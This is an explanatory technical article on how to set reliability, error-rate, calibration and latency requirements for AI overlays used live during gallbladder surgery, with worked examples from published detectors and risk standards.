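# Reliability requirements for AI guidance used live during surgery

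## How live AI guidance works in an operation

Surgeons perform many operations on the abdomen, chest and joints through small incisions, guided by video from a camera inside the body. Live guidance software analyses this video, or data on the position of the instruments, during the operation and shows the surgical team the results in time to affect what they do. Most such systems use machine learning. Engineers train a model on recorded operations in which surgeons have marked the structures of interest, and the model then produces similar marks on new video. These usually appear as points, outlines or coloured regions overlaid on the surgeon's view or on a copy of it.

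Laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder through small incisions, dominates the research. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022) give four reasons in *Computer vision in surgery*: the operation is very common, it follows a standard course, research groups have released annotated videos of it, and its most feared complication usually starts with a visual mistake.

### The gallbladder and the wrong duct

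The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Bile leaves the liver through the common hepatic duct, and a side branch, the cystic duct, connects this main channel to the gallbladder. Below the junction, the main channel is called the common bile duct and continues to the bowel. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery but leave the main channel intact. Damage to the main channel can lead to infection, narrowing of the duct and repeated operations, and Mascagni and colleagues give a threefold increase in deaths within a year.

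Surgical societies recommend a visual check before anything is cut, the critical view of safety (CVS). SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*, guidance from the American society of endoscopic surgeons, gives three criteria:

- The surgeon has cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the lower edge of the liver.
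- The lowest third of the gallbladder is free of the liver, which exposes the surface it was attached to (the cystic plate).
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

*AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) cites video audits in which surgeons had achieved the view correctly in only 9% to 16% of operations. The evidence that the view prevents injuries is also weaker than the view's standing suggests. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) found no statistical link between achieving the view and injury, but it had only four studies to draw on, and in two of them injuries were too rare to show a difference either way.

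The reported rate of bile duct injury depends on which injuries are counted, the type of case and the period studied. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put major injuries at about 0.15–0.36% of operations, and all injuries, including milder ones and leaks, at 0.4–1.5%. The 2025 review *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives a major injury rate of 0.1% for planned operations and 0.3% for emergencies, and Burns and colleagues found the odds of injury 1.74 times as high when the gallbladder was acutely inflamed. *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system* cites an analysis of some 308,000 cases in which the rate fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

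Equipment may matter as well. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports bile duct injuries in 0.72% of robotic-assisted operations and 0.23% of laparoscopic ones. One surgeon interviewed by Peregrin (2025) in *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury* suspects that surgeons save the robot for harder gallbladders. That can't fully explain the difference, since the rate was also about three times as high among low-risk patients.

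The best-known account of why bile duct injuries happen is *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* by Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003). They studied 252 patients with major injuries, using operative notes, X-rays and 22 unedited videotapes, and classified each error as one of perception, decision-making or manual skill. The primary cause was a visual illusion in 97% of cases and poor technique in 3%.

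In the most common type of injury, which made up 61% of the series, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct and deliberately cut it. The neck of the gallbladder was stuck to the common duct and hid the real cystic duct, so the common duct appeared to run straight into the gallbladder. In three-quarters of all cases, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting anything was wrong. *Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy Related Bile Duct Injury* (Hugh, 2008) also describes general agreement that confusing the two ducts is the usual mechanism.

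This understandably attracted developers of image-recognition software. The mistake is one of recognition, the camera is already running, and the tapes held clues that the surgeons missed. In every taped case of the most common type, viewers could see in hindsight that the supposed cystic duct ran behind the first part of the bowel. Software can apply the same test to every frame, unaffected by an earlier judgement. Way and colleagues expected more from technology than from further training.

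However, the 97% figure is not an estimate of how many injuries such software could prevent. The patients were referred to the authors, not randomly sampled. "Misperception" also covered both cutting a visible duct that the surgeon had misidentified and damaging an unseen duct that the surgeon believed was a safe distance away. In the second situation, tissue covered the duct, so it would not be visible in the image a model works from.

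### One frame, from lens to decision

A video frame from just before the surgeon clips the cystic duct begins as light that reflects off the tissue and passes through the lens to the camera's sensor. Smoke from the cautery, blood on the lens, an instrument in front of the duct or poor exposure removes information that no later step can restore. In six of the videotapes that Way and colleagues watched, the surgeon was pulling the gallbladder upwards rather than sideways, which lined up the cystic duct with the common bile duct and made the two easier to confuse.

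The camera's processor turns the signal into video and sends it to the monitor, while a capture device passes a copy to the computer that runs the model. Along the way, compression can blur fine edges and frames can go missing. A different make of camera may render colour and contrast differently from the recordings used in training, which is one cause of what engineers call domain shift. The computer then usually shrinks the frame to the size the model accepts, which obscures small structures such as a thin duct more than large ones such as the liver.

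Next the model computes scores, such as how strongly each pixel resembles cystic duct, and a threshold turns the scores into a label. The model can miss the duct, mark one where there is none, or outline a structure correctly but give it the wrong name. It generally produces some output even for an image unlike any in its training data, unless the designers have built in abstention, which withholds the output when the image is poor or the model's confidence is low. Many designs also average over several frames, which steadies a flickering outline but makes it slower to follow a change.

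The software then draws the overlay, which can introduce new errors. The earlier steps take time, so if the software draws an outline from an older frame on the current picture, the outline can sit beside tissue that has since moved. A solid patch of colour can hide the edge the surgeon needs to see. Putting the overlay on a second screen avoids both problems but makes the surgeon look away.

At the last step, the surgeon may overlook a correct mark, misread it, or accept a wrong one. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues argue that in the operating room, design matters at least as much as the AI's performance. Published evidence on these later steps is limited. Cosma and colleagues found that live studies did not consistently report delay, downtime, recovery after a blocked view, or surgeons' overrides.

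### Four kinds of output

The simplest output is an outline of visible anatomy. Some models draw a bounding box, which is a rectangle around a structure. Others perform segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a structure such as the gallbladder or liver. Both methods mark only tissue in view, so a structure may still lie beneath an unmarked area.

Other systems colour zones as safe or hazardous to dissect. The best known is GoNoGoNet, which its developers trained on expert surgeons' markings of where they would and would not cut. The boundary of a safe zone therefore reflects surgeons' judgement, rather than a physical edge like that of a duct. Cosma and colleagues describe a test on 11 videos of operations with bile duct injuries and 11 without. The injury videos contained more instrument contact outside the safe zone, but the contacts that caused the injuries occurred in hazardous, safe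 and unclassified areas.

A system can also check whether a safety step is complete. DeepCVS, for example, first segments the instruments and the anatomy around the cystic duct, then predicts whether each of the three criteria for the critical view of safety (CVS) has been met. This prediction matters most just before the surgeon applies the clips. The third criterion, that only two structures enter the gallbladder, is hard to check because the system must confirm that no others are present.

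The last kind of guidance aligns a preoperative scan with the patient. Software builds a three-dimensional model from a CT or MRI scan and lays it over the live view, so the surgeon can see things the camera doesn't show, such as a tumour inside an organ or a planned drill path. The model may show the anatomy accurately but in the wrong place, particularly in soft organs that shift after the scan.

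Evidence that a model is reliable for one kind of output doesn't show that it is reliable for another. For example, a model that outlines the cystic duct accurately may still be wrong about whether the surgeon can safely cut it.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers score a system by comparing its output with a reference standard, often labels made by surgeons. A true positive is a structure the system correctly marks, and a false positive is a mark where that structure is not present. A false negative is a structure the system misses, and a true negative is no mark where there is no structure.

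Cosma and colleagues work through a real case in which a team tested a common bile duct detector on 499 short video clips. The published percentages imply 465 true positives, 3 false negatives, 25 false positives and 6 true negatives.

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or sensitivity | Of the clips with the duct, how many did the system mark? | 465 / (465 + 3) | 99.4% |
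| Specificity | Of the clips without it, how many did the system leave unmarked? | 6 / (6 + 25) | 19.4% |
| Precision | Of the marked clips, how many really showed the duct? | 465 / (465 + 25) | 94.9% |
| Accuracy | Of all clips, how many were right? | (465 + 6) / 499 | 94.4% |

Only one of the four numbers, the specificity, shows the problem. The other three look excellent, but 468 of the 499 clips contained a duct, so a program that reported a duct in every clip without analysing any of them would have scored 93.8% for accuracy.

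For segmentation, researchers count pixels instead of clips. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and reference regions, divided by the total area they cover together. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. Suppose the reference region for a duct covers 100 pixels, the predicted region also covers 100, and they share 80. The IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, and the Dice score is 160/200, or 0.80. Because the two measures give different scores for the same prediction, a Dice score from one paper can't be compared directly with an IoU from another.

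IoU and Dice ignore true negatives, which is useful when most of the picture is background. Accuracy counts them, so it can be high even when a model misses much of its target. When researchers tested GoNoGoNet on operations from outside its development set, its overall accuracy was 0.92, but its sensitivity for the safe zone was only 0.52. IoU and Dice don't account for where the missing pixels are, however, so missing twenty pixels along the edge of a duct lowers the score as much as missing twenty at its junction with the main channel.

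Surgeons can also approve of a detector's output when it scores poorly on one landmark. An early landmark detector had an average precision (a summary of precision across recall levels, where 1 is perfect) of 0.074 for the cystic duct, but two expert surgeons judged its displayed landmarks valid in 22 of 23 test videos.

### Why a model has no reliability of its own

All these figures are for a model tested on a particular set of recordings, and they change when the recordings do. Cosma and colleagues describe one model with a mean IoU of 0.96 on a public dataset. Its developers had split the data at random by image, which can put near-identical frames of one operation in both the training and the test set. On private images from elsewhere, the same model missed substantial areas of anatomy. Inflammation is a greater concern. O'Keeffe (2026), in *The digital scalpel*, points out that almost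 all the evidence on automatic CVS assessment comes from planned, largely uninflamed, single-centre cases, the cases in which a good surgeon least needs help.

The result also depends on the surgeon, as it did with imaging long before AI. In 60 of the 252 operations with injuries, the surgeon had taken a routine X-ray of the bile ducts. The X-ray missed the injury in 17 operations and showed it in 43. Surgeons recognised the injury in nine of those 43 images and missed it in 34. In two of the nine, the surgeon had already cut the duct before the film was developed. Surgeons could also fail to recognise what an AI overlay shows. An overlay could help some users more than others. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues expected trainees to gain reassurance from tools that experienced surgeons might find trivial. A claim that a system is reliable therefore needs to name the users, patients and equipment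 it covers.

### What is in clinical use in late 2026

AI guidance that outlines visible anatomy has advanced furthest in Japan. The regulator's register, PMDA's *主たる一般的名称 手術用画像認識支援プログラム* (the category name means "surgical image-recognition support program"), lists four products. Eureka α highlights connective tissue in live video to show the surgeon the plane to dissect. Its maker, Anaut (2024), announced its approval in spring 2024. EIRL Surgery LC displays landmarks during gallbladder removal and gained approval in February 2026, according to Washinmura's *Approval Granted for 'EIRL Surgery LC', an AI System Supporting Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026). The other two products are made by the company Jmees.

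In July 2026, the FDA cleared TESSA, a scan-alignment system for knee surgery. It lays a model from the patient's MRI or CT over live video to help the surgeon place the bone tunnel for a new ligament, according to Becker's Spine Review's *FDA clears Smith+Nephew’s AI-powered arthroscopy platform*. Medtronic has a more limited cleared application for its Hugo robot. The application displays a notice when an instrument leaves the camera's view, MedTech Dive reported.

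Surgeons have used automatic checks of the critical view of safety (CVS) during operations mostly in small studies. The exception in the review by Cosma and colleagues is SurgSmart, which three hospitals deployed and followed for several months. CVS quality scores improved for 15 of 18 surgeons, but there was no comparison group. None of the studies in that review showed fewer bile duct injuries. As of August 2026, according to O'Keeffe, no regulator had cleared a system to judge on its own whether an operation is safe to continue.

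## Deciding what the system may tell the surgeon and which errors are tolerable

The acceptable error rate depends on what the surgeon will do with the output. An outline on the wrong tissue wastes a few seconds if the surgeon uses it to decide where to look, but it could lead to a bile duct injury if the surgeon uses it to decide where to cut. Developers therefore need to decide what the output is for before they set accuracy targets. ISO (2025), in draft guidance on risk management for machine learning in medical devices, recommends fixing the acceptance criteria at the concept stage, before anyone trains a model.

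### Stating the intended use

"Intended use", or "intended purpose", is the regulatory term for the formal description of what a device is for. The UK government guidance *Crafting an intended purpose* asks manufacturers to specify what the product does, whom it benefits, who should use it and where. For live surgical guidance, the description also needs to state when the output appears and what the surgeon should do in response. The table compares vague and testable wording for a hypothetical overlay that outlines hazardous tissue during gallbladder removal.

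| Element | Too vague | Specific enough to test |
|---|---|---|
| User | Surgical staff | Surgeons qualified to remove gallbladders without supervision |
| Operation | Laparoscopic surgery | Planned laparoscopic gallbladder removal, with two named camera models |
| Moment | During the operation | From the start of dissection in the hepatocystic triangle until the clip applier enters the view |
| Output | Identifies critical anatomy | Outlines the area likely to contain the main bile duct |
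| Expected response | Supports decisions | The surgeon stops and re-examines the anatomy before dissecting inside the outline |
| Do not use | When clinically inappropriate | In the most difficult grade of operation, in partial removal of the gallbladder, or to confirm that a structure is safe to cut |

The last row is the hardest to write because the surgeon often learns how difficult the operation is only once the camera is inside. The team must be able to recognise an exclusion at that point. One option is to define exclusions by the Nassar scale, which grades difficulty from 1 to 4 by the state of the gallbladder, the tissue around its duct and artery, and any adhesions.

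A well-written statement of intended use doesn't end the manufacturer's responsibility. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). Surgeons may well leave the overlay on while they apply clips, or assume that unmarked tissue is safe, so the manufacturer has to analyse both possibilities.

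### From a wrong output to an injury

ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) sets out the standard's model of how harm arises, in which a hazard leads through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation and then to harm. For the invented overlay, the hazard is a misleading display. Smoke dims the picture, the AI model misses the main bile duct, and the screen shows no outline. The surgeon takes the missing outline as reassurance and closes the clip applier around the duct. The patient is now in a hazardous situation, and the harm occurs when the surgeon cuts.

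Writing out the chain of events shows where it can be interrupted. More training on smoky images makes the first error less common. The software could also withhold its output when smoke is thick, or the display could make clear that a missing outline means nothing. The manufacturer then has to verify that each measure works and judge the remaining risk.

Many engineers also score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get its priority. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies this method to software that looks for tumours on scans. A missed tumour scores 8 for severity and 10 for difficulty of detection if no specialist reviews the images before treatment. An input of the wrong kind scores 5 for severity and 3 for difficulty of detection, because users would probably notice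 the odd result. If the two failures were equally frequent, the missed tumour would have more than five times the priority. Bile duct injuries would also score high for difficulty of detection, since surgeons in the series by Way and colleagues usually did not notice them during the operation.

A second standard, IEC 62304, governs how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. The Johner Institute's *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)* describes the standard's three safety classes. Software is in class A if it can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or if measures outside the software keep the risk acceptable. Otherwise it is in class B if the possible injury is not serious, and class C if it could be serious or fatal. Unclassified software counts as class C. The class determines how much documentation and testing the manufacturer must do, but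 it doesn't set a required accuracy.

A cut bile duct is a serious injury, so an overlay near the duct belongs in class C unless measures outside the software make the risk acceptable. A manufacturer would have a weak case for counting the surgeon's check before cutting as such a measure when the overlay influences the judgement that is supposed to catch its errors. An X-ray of the bile ducts is a more independent check, although surgeons in Way's series misread most of the X-rays that showed an injury.

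The planned second edition of IEC 62304 wouldn't change much here. It would replace the three classes with two levels and put classes B and C together in the stricter one, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). The new edition was still a draft in October 2026, and Critical Software cites a forecast that it will be published in early to mid 2027.

### What different errors cost

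The same kind of analysis shows why one accuracy target can't cover every error.

| Model error | What the surgeon might do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the main bile duct | Takes the unmarked tissue to be clear | A cut or burned duct |
| Marks a main duct where there is none | Avoids harmless tissue, or assumes the main duct is accounted for and cuts the real one | Delay, or a cut duct |
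| Draws the liver edge a few millimetres off | Usually nothing, because the edge is easy to see | Rarely any harm |
| Marks hazardous tissue as safe | Cuts with less checking than usual | A cut duct that the surgeon may not notice |

The danger of a false duct depends on where the mark falls and what label it carries, so developers should count errors by both. If the mark falls on a strand of fat, the surgeon may only lose time. But the typical injury begins when the surgeon mistakes the main duct for the cystic duct, and a "main duct" label on something else nearby would reinforce that mistake. Labelling the main duct itself as "cystic duct" would be even more dangerous.

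An average score can hide poor performance on a critical structure. Suppose a model has an IoU of 0.95 for the liver, 0.90 for the gallbladder and 0.40 for the cystic duct. Its mean IoU is 0.75, but it is weakest on the structure the surgeon is about to cut. Cosma and colleagues make the same point about small ducts and liver borders. They add that frequent false alerts and oversized hazard zones can clutter the image and erode trust.

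### Stricter limits nearer the cut

Cosma and colleagues argue that whether an AI application is acceptable should depend on how close its output is to an irreversible act and on what an error could cause. EndoDigest, for example, searches a recording for the moment the surgeon divides the cystic duct and saves a short clip as a record of the critical view of safety. In a test at four hospitals, 75% of its 144 clips documented the view effectively. Failing in a quarter of cases may be tolerable here because a reviewer can go back to the full recording, but it would be indefensible in a system that advised the surgeon whether to cut.

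An outline shown during early dissection lies between these extremes. The surgeon can still pull the gallbladder in another direction, look from the other side or clear more tissue, and each step may reveal an error in the outline. Once the scissors close, it is too late for these checks. Even a correct alert may come too late to help if it appears after a dangerous movement has begun.

Strict limits on guidance just before the cut might keep useful help from patients, since guidance at that point could also prevent the most injuries. This objection is reasonable, but it is stronger for warnings than for permissions, because a surgeon who gets a needless warning looks again, while one who gets a mistaken permission has less reason to. What the output claims also matters. Cosma and colleagues mention a system that reports whether the tips of the clip applier are visible. It is used close to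 the irreversible step, but the surgeon can check its answer at a glance.

### "Check this area" and "safe to cut"

The message "check this area" prompts the surgeon to gather more evidence. "Safe to cut" implies that there is already enough evidence, including evidence that no important duct lies underneath, but a camera image can't rule out a duct covered by tissue. Cosma and colleagues therefore advise against "green-light" wording and say that no current evidence supports a "safe-to-divide" signal.

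Safe-zone models blur this distinction. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* defines the "Go" zone as the area where dissection has a low probability of causing a major bile duct injury, and the "No-Go" zone as the area where that probability is unacceptable. The zones come from surgeons' judgement rather than injury counts, although the definitions sound like measured risks. The definitions also leave some tissue in neither zone, and during an operation a surgeon could easily misread what that means.

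Even if the system never labels tissue "safe", an overlay that colours only hazardous tissue can make everything else look approved. Both the display and the training need to make clear that the system has not assessed unmarked tissue.

### A detector with 94% accuracy

Yin, Lien and Chiu (2025) describe the common bile duct detector from the previous section in *Deep learning implementation for extrahepatic bile duct detection*. They trained the model on video from 113 operations at one hospital, in which patients received indocyanine green, a dye that passes into the bile and glows under near-infrared light. For the video test, they cut recordings into five-second clips and recorded the duct as visible if the model detected it more than ten times in a clip. Two surgeons then checked the results.

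The error counts given earlier follow from the published sensitivity (99.36%), specificity (19.35%) and accuracy (94.39%) on 499 clips. An accuracy of 94.39% means 471 correct answers. If *P* clips showed the duct, then:

0.9936*P* + 0.1935(499 − *P*) = 471

This gives *P* = 468, which leaves 31 clips without a visible duct.

| | Duct visible | No duct visible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reported a duct | 465 | 25 | 490 |
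| Model reported no duct | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 468 | 31 | 499 |

If half of 1,000 clips contained no duct, the detector would correctly classify 497 of the 500 with a duct and 97 of the 500 without one. Its accuracy would fall to about 59% (594 correct answers), although the model is the same. It would report a duct in 900 clips and be wrong in 403 of them.

The 59% is uncertain because the specificity comes from only 31 clips. A standard 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from about 9% to 36%, which puts the accuracy on an even mix between 54% and 68%. That range is too narrow, because clips from the same patient resemble each other. The team used two to three minutes of video per patient, so 499 clips would come from only about 14 to 21 people.

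The paper also gives percentages for each Nassar grade, from which the same method recovers the counts.

| Nassar grade | Duct visible: found | Duct visible: missed | No duct visible: false report | No duct visible: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 103 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 142 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 164 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 (hardest) | 56 | 1 | 11 | 0 |

These counts add up to the overall table, although they don't quite match the number of clips the paper lists for grades 2 to 4. In the hardest grade, the detector reported a duct in all 11 clips that had none. The paper lists the specificity for this grade as "not applicable", but by these counts it is zero. The easiest grade had no clips without a duct, so its 100% accuracy doesn't measure false reports.

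The detector made a different mix of errors on the cystic duct. It missed the duct in 41 of 341 clips and falsely reported it in 34 of 158. Its accuracy was 56% in the hardest grade.

Whether this performance is tolerable depends on the intended use. A detector that reports a main duct in 490 of 499 clips gives the surgeon almost no information about whether one is visible. It could still help by showing where a visible duct lies, but the clip test didn't score location. The results also apply only to similar operations, because the team used one camera system and one dye protocol, and excluded patients who needed partial removal of the gallbladder or a switch to open surgery.

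### Calibration and thresholds

Most models attach a score to each output. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, which means that about 90% of outputs scored near 0.9 are right. To check this, developers group predictions by score and count how many in each group were correct. If only 140 of 200 marks scored near 0.9 are right, the model is overconfident, and the developers can adjust the scores so that 0.9 becomes 0.7.

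Calibration depends on the mix of cases. When Yin's detector reported a main duct, it was right 94.9% of the time, so a label of "95% confident" would have been accurate in that test. On the even mix, detections with that label would be right only 55% of the time. Developers therefore need to check calibration on the operations and moments for which the system is intended. Cosma and colleagues found that studies of gallbladder surgery rarely reported calibration, abstention or whether researchers had fixed their thresholds in advance.

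With calibrated probabilities, developers can choose a threshold by comparing costs. Let *p* be the probability that an area contains the main duct, *F* the cost of marking harmless tissue, and *M* the cost of leaving the duct unmarked. Marking the area is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If surgeons judge a missed duct to be 49 times as harmful as a needless mark, the system should mark any area with more than a 2% chance of containing the duct. This threshold is only a starting point, because the harm from a needless mark isn't constant. After twenty needless marks in one operation, the surgeon may start to ignore the marks.

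A "safe" label needs a much stricter threshold, because a surgeon who trusts it may stop checking. If a wrong "safe" label is 999 times as bad as withholding a correct one, the system should show the label only when the chance of a duct is below 0.1%. Demonstrating an error rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent "safe" labels with no duct under any of them, because if no error occurs in *n* independent trials, the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Surgeons cause major bile duct injuries in only about 0.15–0.36% of operations, so a signal that was wrong in even 1% of operations could increase injuries if surgeons followed it.

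The system needs separate thresholds for when to withhold guidance. Low confidence is one reason to withhold it, but a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when an image is unfamiliar, so the software should also check separately for smoke, blood, poor focus and missing landmarks. The screen has to distinguish "nothing found" from "no guidance available", and the team needs a plan for continuing without guidance.

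Abstention can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a model makes errors in 2 of 80 easy operations and 6 of 20 hard ones, an error rate of 8%. If it abstains in every hard operation, the rate falls to 2.5%, but the surgeons who most need help get none. Developers should therefore report how often the system abstains alongside its error rate, for each grade of difficulty. They should also fix every threshold before the final test, because choosing one afterwards makes the results better than they would be on new patients.

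### An illustrative requirement sheet

The sheet below applies to the invented overlay from the start of this section. All the numbers are illustrative, and real limits would have to come from the manufacturer's hazard analysis and testing. The zone is defined by landmarks, as in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026), which lets reviewers check the boundary against visible anatomy.

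| Item | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard zone | The tissue around the main bile duct, below a line through three landmarks: a groove under the liver (Rouvière's sulcus), the base of liver segment 4, and the junction of the gallbladder neck and cystic duct |
| Display | An outline labelled "check anatomy", with no "safe" colour or wording anywhere |
| Threshold | Mark any area with at least a 2% probability of containing the main duct |
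| Calibration | Of areas scored below 2%, no more than 2% contain the duct |
| Missed hazards | In no more than 1% of operations does the surgeon dissect in the zone with neither an outline nor a "no guidance" notice on screen |
| Needless marks | No more than two per operation, on average |
| Abstention | Show "no guidance" when smoke, blood or a missing landmark prevents assessment, for no more than 20% of dissection time |
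| End of use | Replace the outline with "no guidance" when the clip applier enters the view |
| Difficulty | Meet every limit separately in Nassar grades 1, 2 and 3 |

The limit on missed hazards largely determines the size of the test. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 operations with no misses, or about 470 with one. Because the limits apply to each grade separately, each grade needs that many operations. The sheet leaves out grade 4, which made up only 7 of the 113 operations in the study by Yin and colleagues. At that rate, a manufacturer would need about 4,800 consecutive patients to find 300 grade 4 operations.

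## Setting limits on delay and frame rate

The requirement sheet limits how often the overlay may be wrong, but not how late it may appear. Tissue moves while the system works, so developers also need limits on how old the guidance may be, how slowly it may update and how much its timing may vary.

### Processing time, latency, frame rate and jitter

Model processing time is how long the model takes to analyse one frame. End-to-end latency is the time from an event in front of the camera to its appearance, with any guidance, on the display, so it also includes delays from the camera, video transfer, drawing and monitor. Frame rate is the number of images the system processes or shows per second. Jitter is the variation in delay. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the longest response time minus the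 shortest.

Published speeds often measure only the model's processing time. Rodgers, Le and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based single-shot structured-light depth reconstruction for real-time laparoscopic surgical guidance*, report 26 frames per second, or 38.4 ms per frame, for software that estimates the distance to each point in a laparoscope's view. Their timing excluded loading the data and displaying the result. Speed also depends on the computer. In *Augmenting Efficient Real-time Surgical Instrument Segmentation in Video with Point Tracking* (2024), the same method took 38 ms per frame on one machine and 11 ms on another.

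Guidance can be out of date even at a high frame rate. A computer can capture one frame while it is still working on earlier ones, so a system can show 30 images a second that are all 200 ms old. The drill-tracking headset in *HMD-EgoPose* (2022) redrew its display 50 to 60 times a second but updated its estimate of the drill's position only five times a second. Each estimate was about 199 ms old when it appeared and about 400 ms old when the next one replaced it. When the headset's own processor ran the model, the delay rose to about 1.1 seconds.

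Guidance is oldest just before it updates, when its age equals the latency plus the interval between updates. NVIDIA describes a system from ImFusion that overlays a model from a CT scan on laparoscopic video, with a latency below 75 ms and about 13.5 updates a second. At that rate an update comes every 74 ms, so the overlay could be almost 150 ms old before it changes.

The label "real-time" is too broad to set a limit on delay or frame rate. *Deep learning in real-time image-guided surgery* (2025), a review of 27 studies, found that the label most often meant at least 20 frames per second, or up to one second of processing per frame. A one-second delay is fine for a system that checks removed tissue for cancer, but far too long for one that outlines a duct while the surgeon is pulling on it.

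### A latency budget

A latency budget sets a total for the whole chain and divides it among the stages. If the guidance appears over live video, the total can come from how far a mark may trail behind the tissue:

offset = tissue speed × delay

Tissue moving at 20 mm/s travels 2 mm in 100 ms. If the developers allow an outline to trail the tissue by at most 2 mm at that speed, the total delay can be no more than 100 ms. The breakdown of this delay below is illustrative and assumes that the camera and monitor both run at 60 frames per second.

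| Stage | Allowance |
|---|---|
| The camera exposes the frame and sends it out | 17 ms |
| The capture device copies the frame to the computer | 15 ms |
| The computer resizes the frame and runs the model | 25 ms |
| The software draws the outline | 5 ms |
| The monitor waits for its next refresh and changes the picture | 18 ms |
| Reserve for slow frames | 20 ms |
| Total | 100 ms |

The model can use only a quarter of the latency budget. That budget covers the delay before an outline first appears, but not the time it stays on screen. At 25 updates a second, each outline remains for another 40 ms, by which time it could trail by 2.8 mm. To keep every outline within 2 mm, the developers would need to cut the latency to 60 ms or update the outline more often.

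Video equipment can easily use up the whole delay budget. In *Impact of the suboptimal communication network environment on telerobotic surgery performance*, surgeons operated a robot from a hospital 150 km away. Signals took an average of 4 ms round trip, but the video took 92 ms to get from the camera to the monitor. *Early applications of apple vision pro in clinical medicine and medical education* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that sent laparoscopic video to a headset. The delay was about 120 ms with the default settings and under 100 ms at a lower resolution. The team cut this to 60 ms or less by using a faster capture device, computer and network connection rather than a better model.

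A latency figure is hard to interpret without knowing where the measurement starts and ends. In *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, the surgeon's console showed a latency of about 12 ms. That is shorter than the time between two frames at 60 frames per second, so it is unlikely to include the full delay from the camera to the surgeon's eye.

### Measuring the whole chain

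The simplest way to measure delay across the whole chain requires no access to the software. Engineers point the surgical camera at a screen that shows a running timestamp, then photograph that screen and the surgeon's display together. The difference between the two times is the delay. A single reading is imprecise because a 60 Hz screen updates only every 17 ms, so they need to repeat the test many times.

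A timestamp test measures the delay of the picture, but the guidance may arrive later than the picture. To time the guidance, engineers can point the surgical camera at a recording in which a duct comes into view, and use a second camera to film the recording and the surgeon's display together. They then count the frames between the duct appearing in the recording and its outline appearing on the display. If the second camera runs at 240 frames per second, this measures the delay to within about 4 ms, including any delay added by smoothing in the software.

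Software logs are more convenient, but they miss the first part of the delay. The navigation system in *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)* (2026) logs the time from a frame's arrival at the computer to its display, which leaves out the camera and the capture device. The paper also defines a second quantity, the time difference between each video frame and the instrument-tracker reading used to draw on it. The tracker runs at 400 readings a second, so every frame has a reading within about 1.3 ms of it. But the software has to match frames to readings by the time each was captured. If it matches them by arrival time, and the video takes 50 ms longer to arrive than the tracker data, an overlay on an instrument moving at 20 mm/s will run 1 mm ahead of the instrument in the video.

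### When the surgeon's only view is delayed

One way to show guidance is to send the camera's video through a computer, which draws on it and passes the result to the surgeon's main monitor. If the software draws each outline on the frame it came from, the outline fits the tissue. But surgeons then see everything late, including their own instruments, so they may overshoot when they move a hand.

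Researchers have studied this kind of delay mainly for telesurgery, in which a surgeon controls a robot from another site. Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, tested 34 people: medical students and junior doctors who had never led an operation, surgeons with laparoscopic experience only, and five senior surgeons who had used robots. The participants used a surgical robot to touch numbered holes in order, pass a rope from hand to hand, move sticks and transfer rings. The target sat on a platform that moved from side to side 12 times a minute to imitate a living body's motion. Each person worked with added delays of 0, 70, 100, 150, 200 and 300 ms.

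| Task | 0 ms | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holes | 18.8 s | 23.3 s | 23.9 s | 27.9 s |
| Rope | 39.6 s | 44.9 s | 47.5 s | 53.8 s |
| Sticks | 27.2 s | 32.1 s | 34.1 s | 42.3 s |
| Rings | 40.7 s | 47.0 s | 51.2 s | 58.7 s |

People were 13% to 24% slower at 70 ms than with no added delay, and 36% to 56% slower at 150 ms. The difference between 70 and 100 ms was not statistically significant. Mistakes rose less steadily than task time and increased sharply between 200 and 300 ms. This suggests that people slowed down to stay accurate.

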